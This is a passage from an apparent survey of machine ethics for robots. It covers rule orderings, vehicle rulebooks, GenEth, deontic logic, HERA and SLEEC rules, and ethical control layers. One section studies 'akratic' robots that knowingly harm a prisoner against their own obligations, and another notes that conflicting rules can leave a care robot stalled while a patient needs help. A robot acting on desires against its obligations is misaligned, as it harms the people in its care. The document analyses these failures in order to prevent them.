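If the two danger thresholds fall from 1.5 metres to 1 metre, both ways of blocking are good enough for the robot as well as the person. The robot then chooses the one with the longer wait, which is again blocking near A. Bremner and colleagues made this change in their last trial because the arena was otherwise too small for the waiting rule to have any effect. The ethical robot met the stand-in human much closer to the danger than in the earlier trials, and it stood directly on the stand-in's path instead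 of arriving from the side. The thresholds determine how much safety the robot gives up for a better chance of success, and the team acknowledge that the robot's ethics depend partly on them.

### Why the program cannot just ignore small differences

Bremner and colleagues introduced the thresholds so that small changes in sensor readings would not have too much effect on the robot. A more obvious way to do this would be to treat two distances as tied whenever they differ by less than, say, 0.2 metres. That rule can produce a circle of preferences:

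| Candidate action | Person's distance from danger | Robot's distance from danger |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 m | 1.2 m |
| Q | 1.15 m | 0.8 m |
| R | 1.30 m | 0.4 m |

The person's distance from danger differs by only 0.15 metres between P and Q, so they tie on the person's safety, and P wins because it is safer for the robot. Q beats R for the same reason. But R beats P because it keeps the person 0.3 metres further from danger, so each action loses to another.

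The program selects an action only if that action beats all the others. None does here, so the program would select nothing while a person was in danger. A comparison avoids such circles if it is transitive, meaning that if *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, then *a* beats *c*. In the supplement to their paper, Bremner and colleagues give a condition that each measure must meet for the whole order to be transitive: when two actions tie, anything that beats one must also beat the other. Cut-off values meet this condition because two actions tie only if their cut-off values are equal. The 0.2-metre rule doesn't meet it because P and Q tie, but R beats P on the person's distance without beating Q.

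With the 1.5-metre cut-off, the program ranks R above Q and Q above P because all three distances are below the threshold, where every difference counts. The thresholds therefore protect against sensor noise only when all the actions are good enough. If the person is in danger, a centimetre of noise can still change the decision.

The program would also select nothing if two actions were equal on every rule, because neither would beat the other. The supplement assumes that no two actions have the same value on any measure, and leaves removing this assumption to future work.

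### When weights can reproduce a fixed order

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* points out that, with suitable weights, a weighted sum can also make one bad outcome for a person outweigh any benefit under lower-ranked rules. The e-puck robots worked this way. Whether suitable weights exist depends on the smallest possible difference between outcomes under the higher-ranked rule.

For one person and one robot, each with a severity of 0, 4 or 10, the program could minimise *W* × (person's severity) + (robot's severity). The smallest nonzero difference between two actions is 4 in the person's severity, and the largest difference in the robot's is 10. The sum therefore ranks actions in the same way as the fixed order if 4*W* is greater than 10, so a weight of 3 is enough.

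When a second person arrives, the total for the people can be 0, 4, 8, 10, 14 or 20. The smallest difference between totals is now 2, so the weight must be more than 5. With the old weight of 3, bumping into both people and losing the robot scores 34 (3 × 8 + 10), while letting one person fall scores 30 (3 × 10). The robot would therefore let the person fall, although the fixed order ranks that action as worse. A large enough weight always exists when there are finitely many possible values, but the designer has to recalculate it when the situation changes.

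Continuous measures such as distance have no smallest difference, so whatever the weight, a gain in the robot's safety can outweigh a small enough gain for the person. Rounding helps, but the weights soon become very large. In an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres, two distances can differ by up to 3.9 metres. If the program rounds to the nearest centimetre, a rule needs more than 390 times the weight of the rule below it to always take priority over it. With three rules in a fixed order, the highest needs about 150,000 times the weight of the lowest.

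If the measures are continuous, no formula can turn a fixed order into a single score. If one could, each value of the first measure would have its own range of scores, from the worst value of the second measure to the best, and these ranges could not overlap. Each range would contain a different fraction, so there would be at least as many fractions as points on a line, but there are provably fewer. A computer stores only finitely many numbers, so in practice the obstacle is the size of the weights.

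Engineers still want a single score, because standard optimisation software needs one. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) uses a score with an adjustable parameter to optimise rules in a fixed order. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) covers a control method that keeps replanning a short way ahead. It cites earlier papers that calculate weights that make a single score equivalent to the fixed order, and explicit bounds on the size of those weights.

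### A small gain against a large loss

A fixed order gives its strangest results when the actions differ very little on the first rule and a great deal on the second. Suppose one action leaves the person 1.42 metres from danger but destroys the robot, while another leaves the person 1.40 metres from danger and the robot unharmed. Both distances are below 1.5 metres, so the program chooses the first action, destroying the robot to keep the person two centimetres farther from danger.

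Someone who accepts the principle behind the order, that no benefit to a robot can justify harm to a person, might accept losing a robot for two centimetres if the difference were real. But the distances are predicted, and in Bremner and colleagues' trials the simulated walking times were inaccurate enough to make the robot arrive beside the stand-in human's path instead of on it. With errors that large, the difference between 1.40 and 1.42 metres is meaningless, and the program would be destroying the robot because of noise.

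The same fault appears in a hopeless rescue, where the person reaches the danger whatever the robot does. The 2015 consequence engine keeps the robot safe in this case, because every action has the same severity for the person, so the robot's own outcome decides. If the program compared measured distances instead, the predictions might be 0.30 metres for one action and 0.31 for another, and it would choose between them without taking the robot's own outcome into account.

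Dennis, Fisher and Winfield's engine considers all outcomes for humans before any for the robot. They concede that it therefore cannot let a very bad outcome for the robot outrank a mild one for a human, whatever their severity numbers. They suggest that it may be acceptable for a robot to move "too close" to someone if this prevents its own destruction.

One solution is to divide the rule about people into two and put the robot's survival between them:

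1. keep the person at least 0.5 metres from danger;
2. keep the robot at least 0.3 metres from danger;
3. keep the person at least 1.5 metres from danger.

Both actions in the two-centimetre case satisfy the first of these rules, so the second rule selects the one that saves the robot. The order is still fixed and transitive. By choosing a distance, the designer openly makes a trade-off between person and robot. Choosing a distance doesn't help with the hopeless rescue, where both predictions fall short of 0.5 metres and the extra centimetre still determines the choice. For that case, the program could sort distances into half-metre bands and compare only the bands. Two actions in the same band would tie exactly, but predictions of 0.99 and 1.01 metres would fall into different bands.

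### Rulebooks for automated vehicles

A car has many more rules to follow than a NAO robot, and nobody has agreed on a complete order for them. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method that can leave the order of some rules unspecified. They developed it for the self-driving cars of their employer, nuTonomy.

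In a rulebook, each rule is a function that measures how badly a possible course of events violates it, with 0 for full compliance. The function has to give sensible values even when the car must break the rule. A speed limit could measure how long the car stays above 45 km/h, and a rule against harming people could measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The rule against harm then makes the car slow down even if it can't avoid a collision. The rulebook doesn't rule out any outcome completely, because the car must choose something even when every option is terrible.

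The rulebook also gives some rules priority over others. Two rules can have equal rank, or their relative rank can be unspecified. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-priority rule that *x* violates less. If the rules are strictly ranked from highest to lowest priority, this is the ordinary lexicographic order. The thresholded comparison for the NAO robots is an example, with rules such as max(0, 1.5 − *v*), which measures how many metres the person falls short of a safe distance.

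Censi and colleagues illustrate an undecided priority with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane. It has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked | Too close to obstacle | Leaves lane | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | no | shortest |
| b | no | yes | no | second shortest |
| c | no | no | yes | second longest |
| d | no | no | yes | longest |

Avoiding a blockage has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Keeping clear of the obstacle and staying in the lane come between them, and the rulebook doesn't rank these two against each other. All the other paths are better than a, and c is better than d because it is shorter. Path b is neither better nor worse than c or d. If a developer ranks clearance above staying in the lane, the car takes path c and crosses the lane boundary; with the opposite ranking, it takes path b and passes close to the obstacle.

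A planner can't treat an undecided comparison as a tie. Suppose it broke such ties by passenger comfort, and d were the most comfortable path, followed by b and then c. Then d would beat b, b would beat c, and c would beat d because it is shorter, which is the same kind of circle that the 0.2-metre rule produces. The developers at nuTonomy therefore add priorities until the order is complete before the car plans with it. Because priorities can be left open at first, a regulator can fix the most important rules and leave the rest to manufacturers.

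This division of labour works only if manufacturers cannot undo the regulator's choices. Censi and colleagues prove that a developer can make three kinds of change while preserving every existing strict preference between outcomes: adding a priority between two rules, adding a new rule below all the others, or merging two rules of equal rank into one. The merged rule can be a weighted sum, so developers can weight rules against each other only when the rules have equal rank. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a weighted sum as the special case in which all rules have equal rank, and a lexicographic order as the special case in which each rule has a different rank.

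Censi and colleagues also tested how priorities affect an unavoidable crash. They gave the planner of a Renault Zoe two simulated vehicles, which suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and moved slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner chose to swerve into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave the car more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the planner chose to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side.

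Under the rulebook, a faster crash was thus preferable to a slower one for which the car would be at fault. With these priorities, even a slight collision that is the car's fault counts as worse than any collision that isn't, however violent. Placing a rule about the energy transferred to human bodies above both would prevent the worst cases, but fault would then matter only when the predicted energies were equal.

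Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. They estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, and that these would fall into roughly a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and considered the order of the other groups open to discussion. They argued that priorities concerning safety and liability should be set by national or global regulation after a public debate, not by engineers.

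Three papers from 2026 continue the research on fixed orders for vehicles. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* combines such an order with a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* adapts rulebooks to real-time control, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* addresses how to choose actions under risk. Uncertainty makes the problem of small gains more pressing. If the first rule compares probabilities of hitting someone, a strict order would choose a path with a probability of 0.0100 over one with 0.0101, even if every lower rule favored the second path.

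## Rules stated as duties, obligations and exceptions

Most of the rules so far concern physical quantities, such as a person's distance from danger or the energy of a crash. A care robot also has to make choices that such quantities can't settle, such as whether to accept a patient's refusal of medicine or report it to a nurse. Researchers have written rules for these choices as duties that an action fulfils to varying degrees, obligations in a formal logic, principles that a program checks against a model of cause and effect, and instructions with lists of exceptions.

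### Duties learned from ethicists' judgements

Moral philosophers call a duty "prima facie" if it binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, build on this idea because they think that every theory with a single absolute principle has exceptions. It is difficult to decide which duty is stronger in a particular case. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program that learns to make this decision from ethicists' verdicts on examples.

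GenEth describes an action only by how far it satisfies or violates each duty. Positive whole numbers stand for satisfaction and negative ones for violation. For medication reminders, the program and an ethicist arrived at three duties: to minimise harm (from −1 to 1), to maximise benefit (from −2 to 2) and to respect the patient's autonomy (from −1 to 1). A higher harm value means that the action does more to prevent harm. To compare two actions, the program subtracts the values of one from those of the other. If Δ stands for each difference, the learned principle prefers the first action to the second when at least one of these conditions holds:

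- Δharm ≥ 1
- Δbenefit ≥ 3
- Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1

The next table applies the principle to three patients who refuse a dose. The numbers in brackets are the values for harm, benefit and autonomy. The Andersons give the harm and autonomy values in the top row, and the rest are invented.

| If the patient misses the dose | Notify the nurse | Accept the refusal | Difference | Preferred action |
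|---|---|---|---|---|
| they come to harm | (1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −2) | notify |
| they lose a moderate benefit | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 2, −2) | accept |
| they lose a large benefit | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 4, −2) | notify |

In the middle row, notifying the nurse meets none of the conditions. If the program subtracts in the opposite order, accepting the refusal has differences of (0, −2, 2) and meets the last condition. The patient's wishes therefore prevail unless harm or a large benefit is at stake. The threshold rule for refused medicine that Vanderelst and Winfield borrowed from the Andersons works in much the same way. A weighted sum could also produce these three verdicts, but the Andersons say they have proved that fixed weights cannot capture all the relations between duties.

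GenEth finds the conditions by inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces explicit logical rules from examples. An ethicist enters a pair of actions and says which is right. The program starts with a principle so general that every action counts as preferable to every other, then raises the minimum differences until no wrong choice satisfies the principle. If this also excludes a right choice, the program adds an alternative condition to cover it.

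The Andersons publish the steps by which a program learns rules for a car that can take control from its driver. In one case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist judges that the car should not take over. The program learns from this case only that an action must not reduce the driver's autonomy by more than one degree. In another case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist judges that the car should take over, although this reduces the driver's autonomy by two degrees. The program then adds an alternative condition, under which an action is preferable if it improves lane-keeping by at least one degree.

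If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist then has to name a new feature that distinguishes the cases or widen the scale of an existing feature. This is probably the most useful part of the method, because it makes people state a difference they may have noticed but not put into words.

A principle learned from a few cases can give badly wrong results in others. After six driving cases, improving lane-keeping by one degree was enough by itself to make an action preferable. If a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian and the car could steer back, the principle ranks taking control above leaving the driver alone because it improves lane-keeping, but also ranks leaving the driver alone above taking control because it prevents harm. The program then treats the two actions as equally good. The Andersons acknowledge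 that six cases do not cover every situation an assisted-driving system might meet, and they expect further cases to refine the principle.

The medication principle has a different problem if the robot has more than two options. Suppose that accepting the refusal has the values (0, −2, 1), reminding the patient again (0, 0, −1) and notifying the nurse (0, 2, −1). Accepting the refusal beats a second reminder, the second reminder ties with notifying the nurse, and notifying the nurse beats accepting the refusal. Preference is not transitive here, although the Andersons describe it as transitive under such a principle. The reason is the same as for the circle produced by the 0.2-metre rule for distances. A sorting routine that compared only neighbouring actions could put accepting the refusal at the top of the list. The ethicist's cases for this principle involved only two actions, to notify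 or not, so the problem could not have come up in training.

To evaluate GenEth, the Andersons put 28 dilemmas to five ethicists and compared their answers with the program's. The dilemmas concerned medication reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent, and no majority disagreed with it on any dilemma. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. Sixty per cent of the questions came from the training cases. The most disputed question was whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment, which is a conflict between benefit and autonomy.

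The Andersons put the medication principle into a prototype on a NAO, which they believe was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017) describe a later version in their slides *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*. The program turns sensor data into perceptions and fills a table with the duty values of every possible action. It then uses the principle to choose the preferable action, and the NAO's own software carries it out. Dennis and Fisher list some of the duties in the eldercare version, including honouring commitments, staying ready for use and preventing the patient's immobility. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) covers a virtual and a physical version.

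The robot ranks all its actions by the principle, so it can begin an action for ethical reasons. The governor that Ronald Arkin proposed for military robots mainly suppresses unethical actions. Anderson and Anderson illustrate the ranking approach with an imagined care-home robot, ETHEL. It accepts a resident's first refusal of medicine, but by the second reminder a doctor has warned that the resident will soon be in pain, and the robot fetches a nurse. The robot applies the same principle both times, but the duty values have changed. In reality someone has to supply those values, and the principle can't be used to work out from a camera image whether a missed dose counts as harm of degree 1 or 0.

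### Obligations in a logic of belief and intention

GenEth's numbers leave out the robot's beliefs and intentions, which often affect whether an action is wrong. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute represent them in a logic called the *deontic cognitive event calculus*. "Deontic" means concerned with obligation, and an event calculus is a logic for describing what events start and stop over time. According to *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019), the calculus has operators for knowledge (K), belief (B), desire (D), intention (I), perception (P) and obligation (O), among others.

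An obligation has the form:

O(*a*, *t*, *φ*, happens(action(*a*∗, *α*), *t*′))

This means that at time *t*, in circumstances *φ*, agent *a* ought to do *α* at time *t*′. The star shows that the agent is thinking of itself as itself, and not just of some robot with a certain serial number. For a robot that guards a prisoner, one rule might be:

O(guard, now, prisoner in custody, happens(action(guard∗, protect), later))

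The formula has a separate place for the circumstances because, as *Learning Ex Nihilo* notes, an "ought" with only one place leads to contradictions. A standard puzzle, adapted to the guard, has four statements. The guard ought not to injure the prisoner. It ought to be the case that if the guard doesn't injure him, it doesn't call a medic. If the guard does injure him, it ought to call one. The guard injures him. In standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply that the guard ought not to call a medic, and the last two imply that it ought to. With the two-place operator, the obligation to call a medic applies when the prisoner is injured, and the obligation not to call one applies when he is unharmed.

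A program uses such formulas by proving things from them. The lecture slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) include the calculus's rules of inference. Suppose the guard believes that the prisoner is in custody, believes that it therefore ought to protect him, and does have that obligation. One rule then allows the program to infer that the guard knows it intends to protect him. Under another rule, an agent that intends an action perceives the action happening, and in this logic whatever an agent perceives is true. Taken literally, these rules imply that a robot that reasoned by them throughout would always do what it correctly believed it ought to do.

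People often don't. Philosophers use the term *akrasia* for acting against one's own judgement, and Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2014), in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, argue that a robot could do the same. Their example is a robot that knows it ought not to harm enemy prisoners but does so anyway. The slides reproduce their definition, which has eight conditions. For the guard, they are:

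1. The guard believes that it ought to protect the prisoner.
2. It desires to harm him.
3. Harming him rules out protecting him.
4. The guard knows this.
5. When it acts, its desire overrides its belief about what it ought to do.
6. It harms the prisoner.
7. It does so because of its desire.
8. Later, it believes that it should have protected him.

The word "overrides" in the fifth condition is the hardest to make precise. Bringsjord and colleagues describe the condition as humbling, because overriding is purely mechanical in their robots, while in people it usually comes with a surge of emotion. They think akrasia could arise in a robot through poor engineering. They model a robot as a permanent base with removable modules, each with its own set of logical statements, even if the module is a neural network. A module could then supply a desire that conflicts with an obligation stored elsewhere.

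Bringsjord and colleagues report a demonstration in which two real robots faced a temptation to break the principles of just war. The test concerns a failure that engineers should prevent, and it does not measure how reliably a robot meets its obligations. The definition of this failure is still useful, because an engineer could check whether a program can ever satisfy all eight of its conditions at once.

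Proofs in such an expressive logic can take a long time. Even for ordinary first-order logic, which the calculus contains, no method can settle every question in a finite time. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) say in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* that the calculus needs new methods of automated proof, and they sketch an algorithm for part of the task. Researchers have used the calculus to model akrasia, virtue ethics and several versions of the doctrine of double effect, which concerns actions with both good and bad results. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) covers the last of these.

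Bringsjord's group planned to use the slow proofs only for difficult cases. A fast, shallow check first determines whether a situation needs ethical reasoning. If it does, the next layer searches for a similar past decision, and the program uses the calculus only if that search fails. A final layer adds "what if" statements, such as whether someone would have lived if the robot had acted differently. A guard that has to respond within a second would also need a default action for when no proof is ready in time.

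### Several principles and one causal model

Double effect is also one of the principles in HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent), a software library by Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel. A user describes a situation once and then tests it against different ethical principles. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) lists three of them: a consequentialist calculation, the Pareto principle from economics and double effect.

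The user writes down the possible actions, their consequences, the mechanisms that link them and a number for how good or bad each consequence is. Each principle is a logical formula, and the program checks whether the formula is true of the situation. In Dennis and Fisher's account, *a* causes *c* if both are true and *c* becomes false when the program switches *a* to false and leaves the background facts unchanged. If *a* is itself a consequence, the program also removes the mechanism that produces *a*.

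With *u* for the value of a consequence, double effect includes these two conditions:

- if *x* causes *y* and *u*(*x*) < 0, then *u*(*y*) < 0
- the sum of *u*(*c*) over all consequences *c* that occur is greater than 0

The first of these bans using something bad as a means to something good. The second requires the results to be good on balance.

The example of a patient refusing medicine shows how the principles can conflict. In this invented model, notifying the nurse discloses the refusal (−1), and the disclosure leads to treatment (+3). Accepting the refusal respects the patient's wishes (+1).

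| Principle | Notify the nurse | Accept the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total value | required (total 2) | ruled out (total 1) |
| Pareto | allowed | allowed |
| Double effect | ruled out | allowed |

The Pareto principle rules out an action only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Here each action has an advantage that the other lacks, so the principle rules out neither. To apply the principle of double effect, the program sets the disclosure to false, and the treatment no longer happens. The disclosure is therefore a cause of the treatment. Because the disclosure is bad and the treatment is good, double effect forbids notifying the nurse.

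This verdict depends on how the user built the model. If the user instead makes "the nurse knows" a neutral consequence (0) that leads both to the treatment (+3) and to a loss of privacy (−1), switching the loss of privacy to false no longer removes the treatment, so the loss is a side effect and not a means. Double effect then allows the robot to notify the nurse, although the facts and the total are the same as before. The model for the smart home that did not evacuate people because lighting used power had the same fault, and the same change would have fixed it.

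The test for causes also has a weakness, because it does not count an action as the cause of something that would have happened anyway. If a relative would have told the nurse, the treatment would happen without the robot's disclosure, so the disclosure no longer counts as its cause. Double effect would then permit the robot to notify the nurse, even in the original model.

*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) adds Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. The program can check whether an action treats a named person as a means and whether it also treats that person as an end. The paper offers more than one reading of "treated as a means", so here too a user has to settle a philosophical question before the program can produce a result.

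HERA's developers intend it for companion robots, among others, but Nallur groups Lindner's work with studies in robot simulation. HERA has no rule for choosing between principles when they conflict, so someone would have to choose one before a robot worked in a patient's room. It is a good tool for finding such conflicts during development.

### Instructions with exceptions and time limits

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules are closer to the instructions a hospital might give its staff. Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced a method for writing them in 2022. A rule names an event and a response, followed by exceptions. It looks like English but has a strict grammar, unlike the ordinary-language rules some developers give to robots driven by language models. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gave the rules a precise logical meaning,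 so that a robot can reason about them with standard software.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate the method with ALMI, a project that built a prototype home-care robot. The robot, a TIAGo with wheels and an arm, helps a person with mild impairments to cook pasta and calls for help if they fall. Two of its rules are, in simplified form:

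- **Fire:** *when* the smoke alarm sounds, *then* call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **Fall:** *when* a person is on the floor, *then* call emergency support within 4 minutes, *unless* the person does not assent, *in which case* do not call for 4 minutes.

The exception in the fall rule reflects respect for autonomy, but it can conflict with the fire rule. Suppose someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The fire rule requires a call by the third minute after the fall, but the fall rule forbids one until the fourth. SLEEC-TK, a set of software tools, finds such conflicts by translating the rules into a formal language that can express timing and searching for situations in which no robot could obey both. It also finds redundant rules. For example, it would report a new rule to call within 5 minutes of a smoke alarm, because a robot that obeys the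 fire rule already obeys the new one.

SLEEC-TK compares rules in pairs. Another tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, analyses the whole set together with lists of what the robot must be able to do and what it must prevent. It showed that under the ALMI rules the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, because an unconscious person cannot assent. Calinescu and colleagues resolve this by limiting the exception to people who respond. The robot then needs a new ability, such as asking whether the person is all right and recognising an answer.

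To resolve the conflict with the fire rule, Calinescu and colleagues shorten the ban on calling from four minutes to one. This repair is crude. If a fire starts at the moment of the fall, the robot still has to wait a minute before calling. If there is no fire, someone who clearly refuses help is now guaranteed only a minute in which the robot respects that refusal, because after that the rule neither requires nor forbids a call. Making the smoke alarm a further exception to the ban would remove the conflict without weakening the protection for refusals. Calinescu and colleagues do give the fire rule priority in their description of the finished robot, but the revised fall rule doesn't include this.

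The tools can also compare the rules with a model of the robot's design. In one example, the design lets the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The tool produces a sequence in which the robot is fetching ingredients when the person falls, and it takes more than four minutes to call for help. Calinescu and colleagues report no trial of the rules on the robot.

Several groups have extended the tools since 2025. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to explain conflicts to the people who wrote the rules and to help repair them. One of its examples is a deadlock between two ALMI rules. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies LEGOS-SLEEC to a system that monitors patients' vital signs. The tool found that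 the controller would get stuck if a patient withdrew consent during outdoor tracking, because continuing would violate the patient's withdrawal of consent and stopping would violate the monitoring goal.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no conditions with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. This suits conditions such as distress, which varies in strength, but someone still has to decide how much distress is enough to change what the robot does.

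### A rehabilitation robot with nine rules

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, took SLEEC rules as far as a physical robot. They wrote nine rules for a humanoid that helps people with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. One of them applies during training:

- *If* the patient is not exercising, *then* show the next exercise after 1 minute,
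- *unless* the patient did too few repetitions, *in which case* encourage them,
- *unless* the robot has already encouraged them, *in which case* ask on the screen how they want to continue,
- *unless* the exercises have caused a physical problem, *in which case* suspend the session, tell the patient and alert the nurse.

The robot encourages a patient who stops early. If they still don't continue, the robot asks what they want, and if they are also in pain, it calls the nurse. In this version of SLEEC, an exception takes effect only if all the exceptions before it also apply. A patient who completes every repetition and is then in pain meets the condition about pain but not the earlier one about too few repetitions. The program therefore shows the next exercise after a minute instead of calling the nurse.

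De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not interrupt sessions needlessly, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary program. Calinescu and colleagues describe a different meaning for the exceptions, in which the last one that applies decides, so the same patient would get a nurse. Anyone who moves a set of rules from one tool to another therefore has to check how each tool interprets exceptions, as well as the wording of the rules.

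To test their program, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 random combinations of conditions and worked out the correct response to each. The program gave the correct response every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. The time needed to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it mostly stayed below 300 milliseconds for sets of up to about 300 clauses, far more than the roughly 23 clauses in the nine rules.

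In these tests, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot 4 only ran the test software. The software supplied the conditions directly and recorded the responses, so the robot never had to recognise or encourage a tired patient. The results support the claim that the program follows its rules quickly, but do not show whether it would recognise the right conditions in a clinic.

The team then demonstrated the training rule on ARI, a full humanoid robot. ARI displayed an exercise and, in the appropriate conditions, asked the user how to continue. The prototype did not yet implement time limits, so the rule's one-minute rest was not tested.

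### Who writes the rules, who settles conflicts and what the robot has to know

| Approach | Who supplies the rules | How conflicts are settled | What the robot must perceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEth | Ethicists judge cases, and a program generalises | Minimum differences between duties, learned from the cases | How far each action satisfies each duty |
| Deontic cognitive event calculus | Researchers write formulas | Circumstances attached to each obligation, and proof | Events, and what agents believe and intend |
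| HERA | A user writes the causal model and its values | A formula within each principle, but nothing between principles | Which prepared model fits the situation |
| SLEEC | Developers, specialists and users write rules together | The order of exceptions, and people who rewrite rules after automatic checks | Named events and conditions, mostly yes or no |

SLEEC is the only one of the four that sets out to involve the people the robot will serve, though practice can fall short of this. For the rehabilitation robot, De Sanctis and colleagues wrote the rules themselves, then revised them after interviewing four academics in computing-related fields who had all published on SLEEC. They did not interview patients or nurses. Even these academics disagreed about whether withholding someone's data without their consent protects autonomy or simply follows the law.

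The Andersons think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Calinescu and colleagues similarly count cancelling a project as a good outcome if its stakeholders cannot agree on a set of rules.

GenEth's principle can compare any two lists of numbers, so the robot will nearly always have an answer, even if no ethicist considered a similar case. If SLEEC rules conflict in a way that nobody foresaw, the robot may have no permitted action, as in the outdoor tracking example. This is easier to notice than a wrong answer, but it is dangerous if the robot stops while a patient needs help.

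All four approaches also leave much of the difficulty to perception. Under the rehabilitation rules, a robot can use a thermometer to check whether the room is too warm (defined as 26 °C or more), but it is much harder to tell whether a patient is distressed, cares about privacy or is in REM sleep. Mistakes about such conditions can reverse the effect of a rule. If a deaf person falls and does not hear the ALMI robot ask whether they are all right, the robot may classify them as unresponsive. The revised fall rule then requires it to call emergency support, even if the person is shaking their head.

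## Adding an ethical layer to a robot controller

Ethical rules affect a robot's behavior only if a program applies them after the controller proposes an action and before the robot carries it out. Researchers usually put this program in an ethical layer, whose connections to the controller determine what the rules can achieve.

### From proposal to execution

The layer that Bremner and colleagues built for the NAO robots has four modules. One simulates candidate actions, one compares the results using the ethical rules, one plans new actions if none of the candidates is satisfactory, and one keeps a log.

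In one trial, the ethical robot's goal was a safe object, B, while the stand-in human was heading for a dangerous one, A. The controller's task level generated two candidate actions, walking to A and walking to B, and sent both to the ethical layer before the robot moved.

The simulation module then simulated the robot walking to B. It used three models. The model of the robot's controller assumed that the robot takes the shortest path around known obstacles. The model of the person predicted their path by finding the object closest to their line of movement. The world model listed the fixed objects and whether each was safe. In the simulation, the robot arrived at B and the person arrived at A.

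The simulation module reduced this run to the five numbers used in the ordered rules: the three distances that represent Asimov's laws, the robot's walking distance, and its waiting time. Anything else, such as the person's reason for going to A, cannot affect the choice.

Neither proposed action kept the person far enough from danger, so the decision module called the planner, which produced three points on the person's predicted path. The simulation module tested these in the same way. The decision module selected one and passed it to the controller's action level, which turned it into walking movements.

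The layer makes a new choice each time it repeats this process, and the blocking point shifted as new position data corrected the predictions. Once the stand-in human had stopped, walking to B no longer left anyone in danger, so the layer selected that action and the robot completed its original trip.

| From | To | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's task level | Simulation module | Proposed destinations, current sensor data and current goal |
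| Simulation module | Decision module | Five numbers for each destination |
| Decision module | Planner module | A signal to produce new destinations |
| Planner module | Simulation module | Three new destinations |
| Decision module | Controller's action level | One destination |
| All the other modules | Log | Their outputs, with the time |

The data that the ethical layer receives depend on the level of the controller at which it works. Near the motors, it receives commands such as a speed and a turning rate, and at the top it receives a goal. In Vanderelst and Winfield's general design, the evaluation module produces either a number for ranking the actions or a yes-or-no verdict, then sends the controller a signal that enforces or forbids an action.

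Vanderelst and Winfield would also like the layer to infer people's goals. If someone is running down a corridor with a package for room 221, and opening the door to that room is dangerous, a robot that infers their destination can intervene before they reach for the handle. Inferring goals requires a much better model of human behaviour than the NAO experiments used, although a model for one setting, such as a factory hall, may be feasible.

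A layer can also predict outcomes with a trained neural network or a lookup table, such as one listing what usually happens when the robot delivers to a given room. Both take less computing than a simulation, but a simulation can correctly predict outcomes in situations the robot has never met.

### Blocking, choosing and proposing

Dennis and Fisher trace the first implementation of explicit ethical reasoning in a machine to Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The group's 2009 paper, *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan), presents a prototype governor for autonomous weapons, designed to keep lethal force within the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

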